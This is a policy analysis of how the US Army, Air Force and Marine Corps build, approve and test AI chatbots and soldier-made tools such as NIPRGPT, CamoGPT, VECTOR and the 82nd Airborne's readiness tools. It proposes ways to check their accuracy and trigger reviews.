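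Garciga's best example was a pipeline for software that works with hardware. It grew from handling two development efforts at a time to 23, and its latest delivery took about a week instead of the usual 30 to 45 days. Another pipeline releases improvements to the Army's cyber defences every day with little human review. That is a good use of a pipeline, because new attacks appear daily and engineers can measure whether the software blocks them.

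Army Cyber Command has opened a similar route. Lt. Col. Brent Stone, who leads research and development at its innovation centre, told Wills that anyone with a Common Access Card, the department's standard identity card, can upload software for an automated assessment that takes about five minutes. Software that passes every check, Stone said, is "secure enough for deployment to most Army systems at any classification level". The command reports that approval now takes two hours on average, down from seven months.

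This matters for unit-built tools because it also applies to tools built outside the platforms. A lieutenant can use an AI model to write a complete program in an evening and upload it the next morning. Joyce left such AI-assisted coding out of his proposal because it raises separate governance questions. His automatic registry would list only tools built inside a platform, so it could miss the lieutenant's program unless the upload site kept a similar list.

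Project Gatekeeper offers the service to companies. Gabe Chiulli, the acting chief information officer, announced it on 13 October 2026, and it went live ten days later (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). A company submits its code to a version of the Army's pipeline and learns almost at once what it needs to fix, even before it bids for a contract. For now, its staff need a Common Access Card, but the Army plans to admit anyone with an account on Login.gov, the government's public sign-in service.

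The Army also intends to add leading AI models to the checks. Chiulli said in November that this would happen in the next quarter, beginning with OpenAI (Harper, 2026, *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper*). He wants the models to do what existing scanners can't, so that the Army doesn't pay for the same check twice. They should make the security review considerably better, but they look for weaknesses in a company's code, so a company whose product misjudges a water report could still pass.

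David Wright, the Army's chief architect for software, told reporters that Gatekeeper does not lower the security requirements. That may be true, but the wording used to describe a successful result could still mislead buyers. Chiulli described it as a "green check mark" that means a company is "good to go", while Stone's phrase, "secure enough", is more careful. A supply officer who sees a green check next to a product's name will probably not ask which of its qualities the Army checked.

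Chiulli is also trying to get the other services to accept the Army's results instead of building their own systems. That is sensible for security, since the same code has mostly the same flaws in the Navy as in the Army. Results about the quality of a tool's answers transfer less well, because a ship's supply reports use different words from a battalion's. The Navy would have to test the water tool on its own reports.

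Most of the published figures about these pipelines measure speed or volume, and most come from the offices that run them. Those offices are probably right that approvals take far less time. An auditor would also want to know how many faulty releases reached users, how long each stayed in use and who noticed the fault. A factory that keeps good records could answer those questions more easily than most military organisations.

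### From a hackathon to a Marine Corps app

In the last week of October 2026, nine teams of military personnel spent several days building AI tools at a Marine Corps hackathon in California. The winning team made a chatbot for MCCS Connect, an app that helps Marines and their families find services such as childcare and gyms. *Marine Corps moving new chatbot prototyped at recent hackathon into full production* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, as of 23 November, Andrew Barcomb, who manages the app's design, had yet to review the prototype and work out what it needed for production. He was due to do this with the team behind Operation StormBreaker, the DevSecOps platform that the Marines' community services organisation built and runs.

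Most of its mistakes would do little harm. A family given the wrong opening hours for a gym would find out when they arrived. A mistake in answering a Marine who is thinking of suicide could do much more, and the teams tested for that during the hackathon. Barcomb said that the app checks each message before it reaches the language model. If the check finds signs of suicidal thoughts, the app shows text that clinical staff wrote for that situation instead of an answer from the model.

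This is good design because it keeps the model out of conversations where a made-up answer could be fatal, but the risk is now that the check misses a message. "I want to kill myself" is easy to recognise, but "they'd be better off without me" is harder, and Marines may use slang that the developers don't know. To claim with 95% confidence that the check misses fewer than 1% of such messages, the team would need to try 299 varied examples without a miss, preferably written by people who have worked with Marines in crisis. If Marines sent 500 such messages in a year, a check that missed 1% would still let about five through to the model, so the team should also test the model's replies.

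The team can use StormBreaker's scans to confirm that nobody has tampered with the clinicians' text, but not to measure how often the check fails to show it. User feedback won't help much either. Barcomb reads everything people send through the app's contact form, which is a good way to learn about wrong opening hours, but a Marine in crisis who got a bad answer is unlikely to fill it in. Somebody would have to search the chatbot's logs for messages the check missed, under privacy rules that Marines trust enough to keep writing honestly.

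## Research chatbots that became everyday services

The Marine Corps hackathon's chatbot still had to go through a review before Marines could use it. Two earlier military chatbots, the Air Force's NIPRGPT and the Army's CamoGPT, reached more than 700,000 people while they were officially experiments.

### Two small teams and their users

The Department of the Air Force launched NIPRGPT in June 2024 on NIPRNet, the military's unclassified network. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed it, called it an "experimental bridge" to use while commercial products went through security checks. Airmen, members of the Space Force, civilian staff and contractors could register with a Common Access Card and use it free of charge to draft letters, background papers and code. The laboratory said it would measure things such as computing efficiency, use of resources and compliance with security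 rules, but it didn't mention measuring how often the answers were wrong.

Collen Roller, who led the project, described the team as "literally three guys" in GovCIO Media & Research's *How Federal Agencies Are Building Secure, Mission-Ready GPTs*. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, more than 80,000 people tried the chatbot in its first three months, and 700,000 across the Pentagon eventually used it. The larger figure probably includes many who logged in only once. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon's technology chief said in June 2026 that 80,000 personnel had been using commercial AI tools in December 2025. That number is far below 700,000, presumably because he was counting something else, such as current users of a narrower set of products.

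CamoGPT came from the Army's AI Scholars Program, in which soldiers take a two-year master's degree in AI at Carnegie Mellon University and then spend two years building early products at the Army's AI Integration Center. According to Comanse (2025) in *Army Intelligence*, a team of three service members and five contractors began work in autumn 2023 and released the chatbot the next spring. They ran open models from companies such as Meta and Mistral instead of training their own. CamoGPT had about 10,000 users in October 2024, according to TechTarget's *Government use of AI by key U.S. military branches*, and 75,000 by August 2025. It also ran on the military's secret network.

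CamoGPT's official conditions of use were narrow. Tradewinds, a CDAO website, listed it as a prototype at technology readiness level 4 on the usual nine-point scale, meaning that its parts work together in a laboratory. (The department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).) People could enter controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, only for research, development, experiments and related support. Col. Isaac Faber, the centre's former director, said CamoGPT was "not an enterprise or fielded solution" and that its purpose was to find out what soldiers would do with it.

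An experimental chatbot looks the same to an officer drafting a real plan as to one trying it out. In March 2025, the U.S. Army's *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT* promoted both chatbots for real military work, provided an expert checked their answers. Few experts would have had time to check the answers given to tens of thousands of users.

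US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, built its own chatbot, CENTGPT, from NIPRGPT's code. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the command's staff had to attend and summarize far more meetings. Schuyler Moore, then its chief technology officer, told the panel that TechTarget covered that automatic summaries had disappointed because readers disagreed about what was important. Using the chatbot to write code worked much better, partly because programmers quickly notice when code fails. Staff also had some success using it to find the relevant part of a document, which they could then read themselves. A unit with little time for testing would do well to start with tasks like these, where users can easily spot mistakes.

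### Why the Army blocked NIPRGPT

On 17 April 2025, the Army blocked NIPRGPT on its networks. Gabriel Chiulli made the decision as chief technology officer of the Army's cloud agency. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Army Blocks Air Force's AI Program Over Data Security Concerns*, he said that an Army study, Project Athena, had surveyed personnel about their daily use of NIPRGPT, CamoGPT and other models, and that some of the uses they described would put real Army data at risk. He also thought that NIPRGPT's homepage had too many disclaimers for soldiers to know what they were allowed to do, that the Army needed records it could produce on request, and that the Air Force might stop paying for the service.

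Leo Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer, said in Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* that NIPRGPT had been "great for training". But he wasn't comfortable with its security for personal information and, in a couple of instances, sensitive contract data.

Air Force officials declined to comment on the block at the time. They set out their position in the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025), which they cleared for release that July. According to the FAQ, NIPRGPT had an authorization to operate (ATO), independent assessors had checked its security, and a certified team of military hackers had tested both the infrastructure and the models. The FAQ therefore described it as fit for "operational purposes", a much more established role than that of an experimental bridge. Users could not enter personal, health or export-controlled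 data.

The two services agreed that personal data didn't belong in NIPRGPT but differed over whether telling people this was enough. Evaluation reports and award recommendations consist largely of personal information, so a soldier who wants help writing one has a strong reason to ignore the rule. Chiulli, who said "Soldiers will soldier", thought clearer guidance would not have solved the problem.

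Pentagon policy encourages organisations to accept each other's ATOs but doesn't require it. A former Air Force adviser told Air & Space Forces Magazine that rejecting one was unusual but not unheard of, while John Weiler, a campaigner for better military IT, called the block unprecedented. Such refusals are allowed for a good reason, since an Air Force official who accepts a risk for an experiment shouldn't automatically accept it for the Army's contracts and personnel files. But they can leave a joint headquarters with a chatbot that works on one officer's computer but not on another's, and each service has to repeat much of the same assessment.

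The dispute was almost entirely about data. Chiulli and Garciga did not cite wrong answers among their reasons, and the Air Force made each user responsible for checking whether answers were true. A shared error rate for a task such as summarizing regulations would have been useful to both services, whatever they decided about the network.

Weeks after the block, the Army opened its Enterprise LLM Workspace, which runs on Ask Sage, a commercial platform that gives access to many models and controls which data each user can reach. In the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*, Chiulli said that the tool had updated 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week and that a person would need about ten minutes to review each one. At that rate, checking them all would take 50,000 hours. Checking a random 299 would take about 50 hours and, if all were right, would support a claim that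 fewer than 1% were wrong. Almost 3,000 people could still have a wrong description, so people would also need an easy way to report and correct errors.

### After GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025. The Air Force closed NIPRGPT on 31 December, months earlier than planned. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reported that users had three weeks to move their work without an export tool. They would lose access to their chat histories, and their uploaded files would not move to the new platform automatically.

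Users also had to change models. NIPRGPT had run customized versions of several public models, while GenAI.mil started with only Google's Gemini. A staff that had spent months refining instructions for a weekly report had to retest them, and losing the old conversations made it harder to compare new answers with old ones.

CamoGPT survived in a smaller role than its developers wanted; they had hoped to make it a formal Army programme. An Army spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* said in January 2026 that CamoGPT had spread "in the absence of an enterprise AI platform" and returned to research once the Workspace opened. The Army now uses it to test agents and other new ideas, which is close to its original purpose.

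### Searching Army training materials for diversity content

CamoGPT, a laboratory prototype, had meanwhile been used for more than research. WIRED reported in March 2025 that the Army's Training and Doctrine Command was using it to find material about diversity, equity and inclusion in training documents so that officials could remove it. Officials were thus using a prototype to help decide what soldiers would learn.

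The results of that search are not public, but a wider purge of Pentagon websites at about the same time went badly. Officials told the Associated Press (*The Pentagon's DEI purge*, 2025) that the department had relied largely on AI commands to search for dozens of words, including "gay", "bias" and "female". A program then marked matching pages for removal. The department took down pages about the Navajo Code Talkers and Jackie Robinson, and images of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima. Its spokesman partly blamed "the realities of AI tools and other software". The Associated Press doesn't name CamoGPT, so CamoGPT may not have made these mistakes, but a test of it should have checked for mistakes of this kind.

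The command would first have needed a clear definition of what to remove. Officials working on the websites couldn't agree whether the first woman to fly a fighter counted as history or as diversity content. To test the definition, two people could have independently sorted the same hundred documents. If they had disagreed on twenty, the command would have needed to fix the definition before testing any software.

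Next, it would have had to count both kinds of error: documents the chatbot missed and documents it wrongly flagged. Suppose 2% of 10,000 documents, or 200, fall under the order. Even a chatbot that finds 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 190 documents correctly and 490 by mistake, so 72% of the flagged documents should stay. People could read all 680 in about 57 hours, at five minutes each.

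Testing for missed documents takes longer. To claim that the chatbot misses fewer than 5%, the command would need 59 documents that fall under the order, and the chatbot would have to find every one. If 2% of documents fall under the order, somebody would have to read about 2,950 randomly chosen documents to find that many, which takes 246 hours. Reading all 10,000 would take 833 hours. For a single search of this size, the command might reasonably skip the chatbot and read everything, or accept a weaker claim about misses. The chatbot makes more sense for a million documents, because the test stays the same size.

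Human review of the flagged documents would correct false alarms only if reviewers felt free to disagree with the software. In the website purge they often didn't, as officials told the Associated Press that leaving up a forbidden post could get senior leaders disciplined or fired, so people erred towards removal. A better procedure would have moved documents to a holding area for some weeks instead of deleting them, and had a second person review a sample of the removals.

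### DeepSeek and other unapproved services

In late January 2025, Pentagon staff used work computers to access the new chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, for at least two days before the department began blocking it. Bloomberg's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025) reported that the block started late on a Tuesday and that some people could still access it on Wednesday. The Pentagon was still working out how many employees had used the website. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores users' data on servers in China, under Chinese law.

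Bloomberg described two other ways military personnel used DeepSeek. Some had downloaded an earlier version of its code to their workstations in autumn 2024, and security teams raised no concern because they hadn't noticed the connection to China. A model that runs entirely on a local machine needn't send anything abroad, but the downloaded code could contain a security flaw and the model's answers could be slanted. Thousands more used DeepSeek through Ask Sage, which the department had authorized and which didn't connect them directly to Chinese servers. A single count of "DeepSeek users" would combine all three groups, even though their risks differ.

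The services had no common rule. The Navy told its people not to use DeepSeek at all. The Air Force had no specific guidance on DeepSeek but restricted what people could enter into any commercial chatbot. In 2024, the Army had advised its commands not to ban generative AI outright.

There appears to be no public survey or audit of how many US military personnel use unapproved AI. A review by the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) covers the closest equivalent, unauthorized messaging and video apps. It cites one evaluation in which staff sent home at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic reported using unapproved video services and their own laptops and phones for work. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) cites a survey in which 27% of government professionals said they use AI tools their organisation hasn't sanctioned. The figure comes from Thomson Reuters, which sells AI products to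 governments, and isn't specific to defence. Some respondents will also have been reluctant to admit using unsanctioned tools.

### Whether an official chatbot replaces the public ones

The Air Force built NIPRGPT partly to keep sensitive data out of unauthorized chatbots. Roller's team expected most people to bypass the government's systems and use ChatGPT anyway, and thought those who did try NIPRGPT might ask it how to make something destructive. Roller said they were "completely shocked" by the demand. The team found that people mostly wanted to save time on chores such as presentation outlines and notes from several meetings.

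This is good evidence that people will use an official chatbot if it is free and easy to reach, but weaker evidence that they stop using others. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people in a headquarters use a public chatbot, and 500 sign up for the official one. Many of those 500 may never have tried AI before, so the number using the public chatbot could fall to 50 or stay at 200 without changing the official figure. NIPRGPT had been open for seven months when Pentagon staff went to DeepSeek's website, so its availability did not stop everyone from trying other chatbots.

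People may also turn to public chatbots when an official chatbot's rules exclude something they need. GenAI.mil, like NIPRGPT, does not allow personal or health information, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance*. A sergeant with evaluations due therefore still has a reason to enter personal information, which the department especially wants to protect, into a public chatbot on a phone.

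People can also use an approved chatbot for unapproved tasks. Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) reports that clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs used two general chatbots for patient documentation. The department had approved both for its staff but had not classed them as high-impact, a label for AI uses that need extra safeguards.

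Even so, an official chatbot has the one clear advantage of keeping records the department can examine. The Air Force logged and audited all use of NIPRGPT. If a clerk pastes a personnel file into an official chatbot, an auditor can find it and the department can change the rules or the software, whereas the department will probably never know if the clerk uses a public chatbot on a phone.

The Army could find out how much people use official chatbots in place of public ones. It blocked NIPRGPT on 17 April 2025, some weeks before the Workspace opened. If network logs show that visits to public chatbots rose after the block and fell once the Workspace opened, the official tools were probably keeping people away from the public ones. The logs would not cover personal phones, so the Army would also need an anonymous survey. It would have to allow for other changes in those weeks, such as the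 release of a popular new model.

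## Two soldier-built Army tools, one praised and one suspended

NIPRGPT and CamoGPT each had a small development team and the support of a laboratory or research centre. In February 2026 the US Army had to answer questions about two AI tools that individual soldiers had built on approved platforms. It praised one, a set of readiness tools in the 82nd Airborne Division, as an example for other units, and suspended the other, a promotion adviser called VECTOR, within days of it appearing.

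### A battalion's readiness picture

The 82nd Airborne must be able to send troops anywhere in the world within 18 hours, so its commanders often need to know which soldiers and equipment could leave today. Warrant Officer Charles Davis, chief maintenance officer of the division's 319th Intelligence and Electronic Warfare Battalion, built tools that combine personnel, equipment and property records into a "live snapshot" of the unit. He made them in Maven Smart System, a platform he had not used before 2025. The battalion has used the tools since October 2025, and they have begun to spread to brigade level, according to DefenseScoop's *An 82nd Airborne unit built its own AI tools*.

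Davis said he started building because "no one told me I couldn't". DefenseScoop doesn't mention anyone testing the tools before the battalion relied on them. The battalion's executive officer said the tools cut monotonous staff work and help commanders decide faster. Both claims are plausible, but neither is about whether the numbers are right.

No fault in the tools has become public, and Davis was well placed to build them. A maintenance chief who sees a truck listed as ready while it sits in pieces in the workshop will know something is wrong. Staff at brigade level are further from the workshop and less likely to notice the error.

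A live snapshot also shows only what the databases contain at that moment. Suppose a soldier counts as ready to deploy only if five records agree, such as a medical check and a weapon assignment, and 2% of records are out of date. If the outdated records are scattered at random, 9.6% of soldiers have at least one (1 − 0.98^5). In a battalion of 400, about 38 soldiers could then have the wrong status, even if the software makes no mistakes. The battalion could check this by comparing the status on the screen with the actual status of 59 randomly chosen soldiers.

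Combining the records also creates a secrecy problem, because an enemy could learn much more from a current list of everything a rapid-response unit can and can't deploy than from one soldier's dental record. Maven controls who can log in, but somebody still has to decide who should see the combined information as more headquarters start using it.

### A promotion adviser that lasted a few days

A non-commissioned officer (NCO) built VECTOR in Army Vantage. In early February 2026, a message promoting it spread through Army circles and on social media. DefenseScoop's *Meet VECTOR* reports that the message promised help with writing performance evaluations and preparing for promotion boards, the panels of senior leaders who decide who moves up a rank. VECTOR would build a profile of a soldier from rank, job, position and unspecified "board data", then use past board results and scoring rubrics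 to show how the soldier compared with peers.

The message also promised to protect personal information, keep each user's session separate and give only anonymous, combined statistics about past boards. Within days, the Army suspended VECTOR for a "compliance review". An Army spokesperson, Cynthia Smith, said that the NCO had made it to help others understand the personnel process and that the Army had not officially approved it. She denied that it had access to "historic, sensitive data". She did not say whether the rest of the message was accurate or how many people had used VECTOR.

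The Army hasn't explained who raised a concern or what it was. The timing suggests the message itself drew attention to VECTOR. If so, the Army was lucky, because an NCO who quietly shared the same tool with forty colleagues might have kept it running for months.

Smith's denial addresses the privacy concern but raises one about accuracy. If VECTOR had no records of past boards, it could not reliably tell a sergeant how he compared with his peers. A language model asked for such a comparison may well make one up, and the sergeant would have no way to tell. Carlton Haelig, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that without the data, VECTOR was an experiment "not ready for prime time", and that if it did have the data, he would first ask how its builder got access.

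Even anonymous statistics could have exposed people. Suppose the tool reports that ten sergeants in a small specialty averaged 7.0 out of 10, and that the nine stationed in the United States averaged 7.5. The ten scores add up to 70 and the nine to 67.5, so the one sergeant stationed abroad scored 2.5, and colleagues will know who that is. A reviewer can check for this problem by requesting statistics on overlapping groups and subtracting the totals. Refusing statistics on very small groups, a common safeguard, wouldn't help here, since neither ten nor nine is especially small. The tool would also have to limit which groups a user can compare.

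Later that month Leo Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer, said in a statement that VECTOR had been "briefly taken offline". This suggests it came back online, but he didn't say when, what the review found or whether the tool had been changed. The Army does not appear to have published anything about VECTOR since.

Garciga also called the review "a standard practice for newly developed capabilities". This is hard to reconcile with the rules his office had issued seven months earlier, which say a tool inherits its platform's authorization to operate (ATO) and needs no separate certification. DefenseScoop reports no such review of the 82nd's tools, which by then had been in use for about four months. The Army most likely reviews a new tool when somebody draws attention to it.

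Haelig thought the episode was a sign of "a healthy ecosystem", because the tool was administrative and the stakes were fairly low. He worried more about an unauthorized tool in combat. That does seem the greater concern, though the stakes could still be high for a soldier who prepared for a promotion board using invented statistics. Justin Lynch of the Atlantic Council said that evaluations depend partly on how well supervisors write, so a good writing aid could make them fairer to soldiers whose supervisors write poorly. He wanted verification and validation first, and then only as many rules as safety requires.

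### The "safe playground"

Garciga compared both tools to children's play on a good playground, where soldiers are free to run around on equipment without sharp edges, with "a fence around it and some cameras" to keep out hostile actors. He said the Army should bring in commercial products safely, protect its data, and then trust people to experiment, and he accepted that there would be mistakes.

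There is a good case for this. He said that two years earlier some of these systems had been available only at corps level and above, and that some platoons now used them. A warrant officer who had to wait a year for approval would probably have given up or kept the readiness figures in a spreadsheet, which nobody would have reviewed either.

Garciga said that the platforms' technical limits usually catch people who try something they shouldn't, such as "an intelligence-type function" on a platform that isn't ready for it. The office then treats the case mainly as a training problem. Such limits work on things a computer can recognise, such as who is logged in, which data they open and what the tool connects to.

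In the VECTOR case, if Smith was right, such limits may have worked as intended by keeping past board results away from the NCO's tool. But nothing on the platform stopped the NCO from advertising that the tool used those results. To catch a mismatch like that, someone has to compare the tool's description with its data connections, which takes a few minutes if the platform lists both.

Basic access to Vantage, which includes the right to create applications, requires only a Common Access Card and a certificate from cyber awareness training. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in March that the Army now requires the baseline course only every five years, although commanders can order more. The course covers threats such as phishing, so even taking it every year wouldn't teach anyone to test a readiness tool. Garciga's office also ran a regular "lunch and learn" on AI that attracted hundreds of people.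 He considered it the office's greatest success in training, but voluntary sessions tend to attract people who are already interested.

The Army's prizes give builders little extra reason to test. In April 2026, 42 teams spent five days learning about and building AI workflows in a competition called Vantage Edge 2. Sulzona and Daker (2026), in *Soldiers don't wait for AI. They build it*, list the judges' scoring:

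| Criterion | Points out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Mission impact and value | 30 |
| Technical depth and sophistication | 25 |
| Innovation and ambition | 25 |
| Execution quality and completeness | 15 |
| Human-AI collaboration (bonus) | 5 |

The rubric gave no points specifically for testing or safety, though accuracy could count under execution quality. The teams also had a class on Palantir's evaluation tools, gave live demonstrations and answered questions. The judges scored technical depth on a scale with fully automated action by AI at the top, so a team could lose points for keeping a person in charge of each step. Palantir, which benefits when soldiers build more on its platform, helped write the rubric and had staff on the judging panels.

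The entries included legal help for commanders handling military justice cases and a tool for forecasting evaluations. The winning team, from Corpus Christi Army Depot, built an aircraft maintenance dashboard covering material, labour, budget and execution. When the article appeared four days after the competition ended, winning workflows were already live on Vantage. That speed is impressive, but it leaves very little time to find out how often a workflow is wrong.

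### A cadet who could not see where the documents went

A trial described by MIT Lincoln Laboratory shows how safeguards can help a novice. Joshua Lynch, an Air Force cadet with no coding experience, wanted to know whether he could build a working program for his kind of tactical team entirely by giving instructions to chatbots, a practice known as vibe-coding. Laura Niss, a laboratory researcher, mentored him and tracked how his view of the chatbots changed.

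The cadet had three months and paid versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, which he used mostly through their ordinary chat pages. He first planned a battlefield application that would recognise targets, manage communications and carry out autonomous strikes. The chatbots often changed parts of the code he hadn't asked about, so he learned to split the work into small pieces and redirect the conversation when it went off topic. He spent most of the project learning to work around the chatbots' limits.

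The cadet ended up with a much smaller application, built in Google's AI Studio, that analyses tactical maps and drafts planning documents. It worked as a prototype but was not secure enough for its intended use. He thought it read documents on his own computer, but it sent them to a Gemini model. With real mission plans, that could have been a serious leak.

He had no easy way to see this, because the application would look the same either way. A programmer would have found the connection in the code. A novice could have turned off the computer's network connection and tried to analyse a document, since an application that needs Gemini would have failed at once. But he would have had to suspect the problem to think of that test.

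The cadet did notice that the chatbots made mistakes on subjects he knew well, which is probably the most useful finding for military units. A soldier who builds a tool for familiar work can judge its answers but not its code, while an outside programmer can usually judge only the code. Niss concluded that such prototypes are a good way for people without technical training to show experts what they need, and the laboratory's account describes code review as a bottleneck.

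The trial had one participant and no comparison group, so it can't show how often novices make this kind of mistake. Its methods are also dated. The laboratory notes that programmers now normally use AI inside a development environment instead of a chat page. A cadet with current tools would probably get further in much less time. An AI reviewer could also trace where the documents go, if somebody ran it.

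The trial supports Garciga's case for approved platforms. If the cadet had built the application on one that blocked unapproved outside services, the documents could not have gone to Gemini without permission. But a platform would not have caught an error in how the application read a map, and the cadet would have had to find any such error himself.

### Testing Joyce's review trigger

In March 2026, a month after the VECTOR episode, Joyce published his plan for an automatic registry of tools and a review of those that last 90 days, rank among the most used and spread to at least two organisations. Most of the plan deals with what happens next to the tools that meet all three criteria.

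Joyce proposes three levels. At the first, soldiers build what they like on approved platforms. When a tool meets the threshold, the unit's Operational Data Team judges its effect on the mission and whether the unit can sustain it. If the tool looks useful to others, the Army's Combat Capabilities Development Command does a technical review. A tool that passes moves to the second level, where it gets an official owner and engineers to maintain it. A few tools would reach the third level and serve the whole Army. Offices would have to search the registry before buying new software. A soldier whose tool saved money could receive up to $25,000 under an existing award scheme.

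The plan would solve a safety problem. Davis will eventually change posts. If somebody later renames a database field, his readiness tools might start leaving out a company's vehicles, and the brigade would have nobody to call. A named owner and an engineering team would make that much less likely.

As a safety check, however, the trigger depends on users noticing errors and abandoning bad tools. Suppose 50 of 100 new tools are inaccurate. If the errors are obvious, users might drop 40 of the bad tools and keep all the good ones, leaving 10 bad tools out of 60, or 17%. If the errors are invisible, users have no reason to prefer the good tools, and about half of those still in use will be bad however long the trial lasts. Ninety days of use is therefore strong evidence about a tool that predicts whether a truck will start, but almost no evidence about one that decides which reports an officer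 never sees.

A tool that people use 50 times a day and that is wrong 1% of the time would give about 45 wrong answers in the 90 days before a review could begin. If "most used" in the ranking rule meant the top 100 tools on a platform, reviews would cover 10% of the tools when there were 1,000 and 0.5% when there were 20,000. A ranking is attractive because it keeps the reviewers' workload steady, but as the platform grew, a larger share of its tools would never get a review.

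Neither of the Army's two tools fits the trigger well. VECTOR was offline within days, well short of 90 days. By February, the 82nd's tools had lasted long enough and were spreading, but a tool for one battalion and part of a brigade could easily rank too low on a platform with users across the military.

Joyce designed the trigger to find tools that deserve scarce engineers, and it seems good for that purpose. He didn't design it to find dangerous tools, so a commander would be wrong to treat the lack of a review as a sign that a tool is harmless.

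### A trigger based on data and consequence

A safety trigger should apply before people rely on a tool, and it should depend on what the tool could do to them. One version would call for a review in any of these cases:

- The tool shows its users data that they could not open themselves, or combines records into something more sensitive than its parts.
- A mistake could injure somebody or affect a person's career, pay, medical care or legal position.
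- The tool changes official records or sends instructions without a person approving each one.

A new data source or a new group of users would restart the check. The table compares how these two triggers apply to the Army's tools and to two hypothetical tools.

| Tool | Review under Joyce's trigger | Review under a data-and-consequence trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 82nd's readiness tools | Possibly, after 90 days, if they rank high enough | Before the battalion uses them to decide who can deploy, and again before the brigade does |
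| VECTOR, as advertised | None, since it lasted only days | Before anyone but the builder uses it, because of the board data and the career advice |
| VECTOR, as the Army described it | None, for the same reason | Before anyone but the builder uses it, because of the career advice |
| A formatter for leave notices with 5,000 users in many units | Yes, after 90 days | None |
| A list of bridges that can carry a tank, which two engineers consult twice a month | None, because hardly anyone uses it | Before the first real convoy |

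An engineer could check every bridge on the list against its official load rating in a few hours, and one correction might save a tank crew. Reviewing the popular formatter could save more working time, but the soldiers it affects will notice most of its errors without a review.

The platform could apply the data rule automatically by comparing what a tool can read with what each user is allowed to read. This check would have flagged VECTOR if the message was true. The rule on consequences is weaker because it relies on the builder's own description, so a reviewer should check a random sample of the tools that builders described as harmless.

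This trigger would also produce many more reviews than Joyce's. Vantage holds a lot of personnel and readiness data, and half the tools on it might affect somebody's pay or career. Unless most reviews took less than an hour, the queue would grow until soldiers started building elsewhere. The two triggers work best together. Reviewers would use a tool's data and consequences to decide whether it needs checking early, and how much it is used to decide whether it deserves an owner. The registry would supply the facts for both decisions.

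### What the Army had in place by December 2026

As of early December 2026, the Army does not appear to have published a registry of soldier-built tools or a policy requiring a review of each one. Several memoranda from its chief information officer cover parts of the problem.

The closest thing to a registry is in the U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024). Under the guidance, commands "should" track their AI tools and enter all AI investments in the Army's portfolio system. Developers should test generative tools in a controlled environment, keeping in mind that the same question can produce different answers, and users should "distrust and verify" every output. This advice is sensible and would have helped with VECTOR. But an NCO who builds a tool for free in the evening may not think of it as an investment,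 and "should" leaves commands a lot of freedom.

The U.S. Army's *Army Low-Code/No-Code Development Guidance* (2025) is the main policy on tools that people build with little or no programming. It makes an "application owner" responsible for maintaining each application and controlling access to its data. Platform owners must scan for security weaknesses, track platform use and report every quarter on deployment speed, adoption and security incidents. Nobody has to report wrong answers, so if VECTOR had given a thousand soldiers invented statistics, the quarterly report could have counted their use of the tool as successful adoption.

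The guidance lists Vantage as an approved platform but doesn't mention Maven, where Davis built his tools. According to the guidance, the Army had six data platforms in July 2025. It had seven by September, and the seventh may be Maven. That month, the U.S. Army's memorandum *Army Data Modernization and Centralization to Vantage* (2025) directed all commands to move their business and readiness data to Vantage by 31 March 2026 unless they obtained an exception. It is unclear how this affected the 82nd's tools. If the battalion had to rebuild them or connect them to new tables, it should have repeated any tests, because two databases can define "ready" differently.

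The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) also requires application owners to keep prompts and AI-generated content that qualify as official records, explain how they decided which ones qualify, and be able to produce them for public requests. Few sergeants will know about these duties, but a platform could handle most of them. The records would also help with safety, because a reviewer could read what VECTOR had told people.

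As of December 2026, the web page of the U.S. Army's chief information officer still listed the 2019 edition of the Army's main IT regulation as in force, with a revision in progress. The office now runs Vantage, so it could add an automatic registry there without asking another organisation. It also oversees the Army Analytics Group, whose services include "assurance reviews" of machine-learning models before deployment and advice on software that commands develop outside the formal acquisition process. These services are close to what a soldier building a tool needs, but the page does not present them as a required step.

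Soldiers are also getting more data to build with. The Army Data Operations Center opened in April 2026 to help units reach data behind other organisations' security boundaries. Its director, Col. Reginald Evans, promised to "knock that boundary down", and his deputy said that problems which once took two months now take days. *Army extends ADOC pilot by a year* (Harper, 2026) reports that the pilot will run until October 2027. Faster access would have made Davis's work easier, and the next tool like VECTOR might actually have the board data. Units already have to file a ticket with the center, so it could add questions to the form about what the tool will do with the data and who will see the result.

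## Army units that test their own tools in exercises

A unit that can't get an independent test for its new tool can still try the tool in an exercise. A large exercise provides the ordinary troops and near-combat conditions that an operational test needs, but not necessarily a tester with no stake in the result. In most of the Army's recent exercises with AI, the units that used the tools also judged them.

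### A bot for each staff section

In April 2026, the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division spent ten days fighting Geronimo, the resident opposing force at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana. Over the previous year, the brigade's personnel, intelligence, operations and logistics sections had each built a bot by giving a language model Army doctrine and the brigade's procedures and formats. Col. Ryan Bell, the brigade's commander, told reporters in June how the bots had performed, according to the transcript in Wright's *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (2026).

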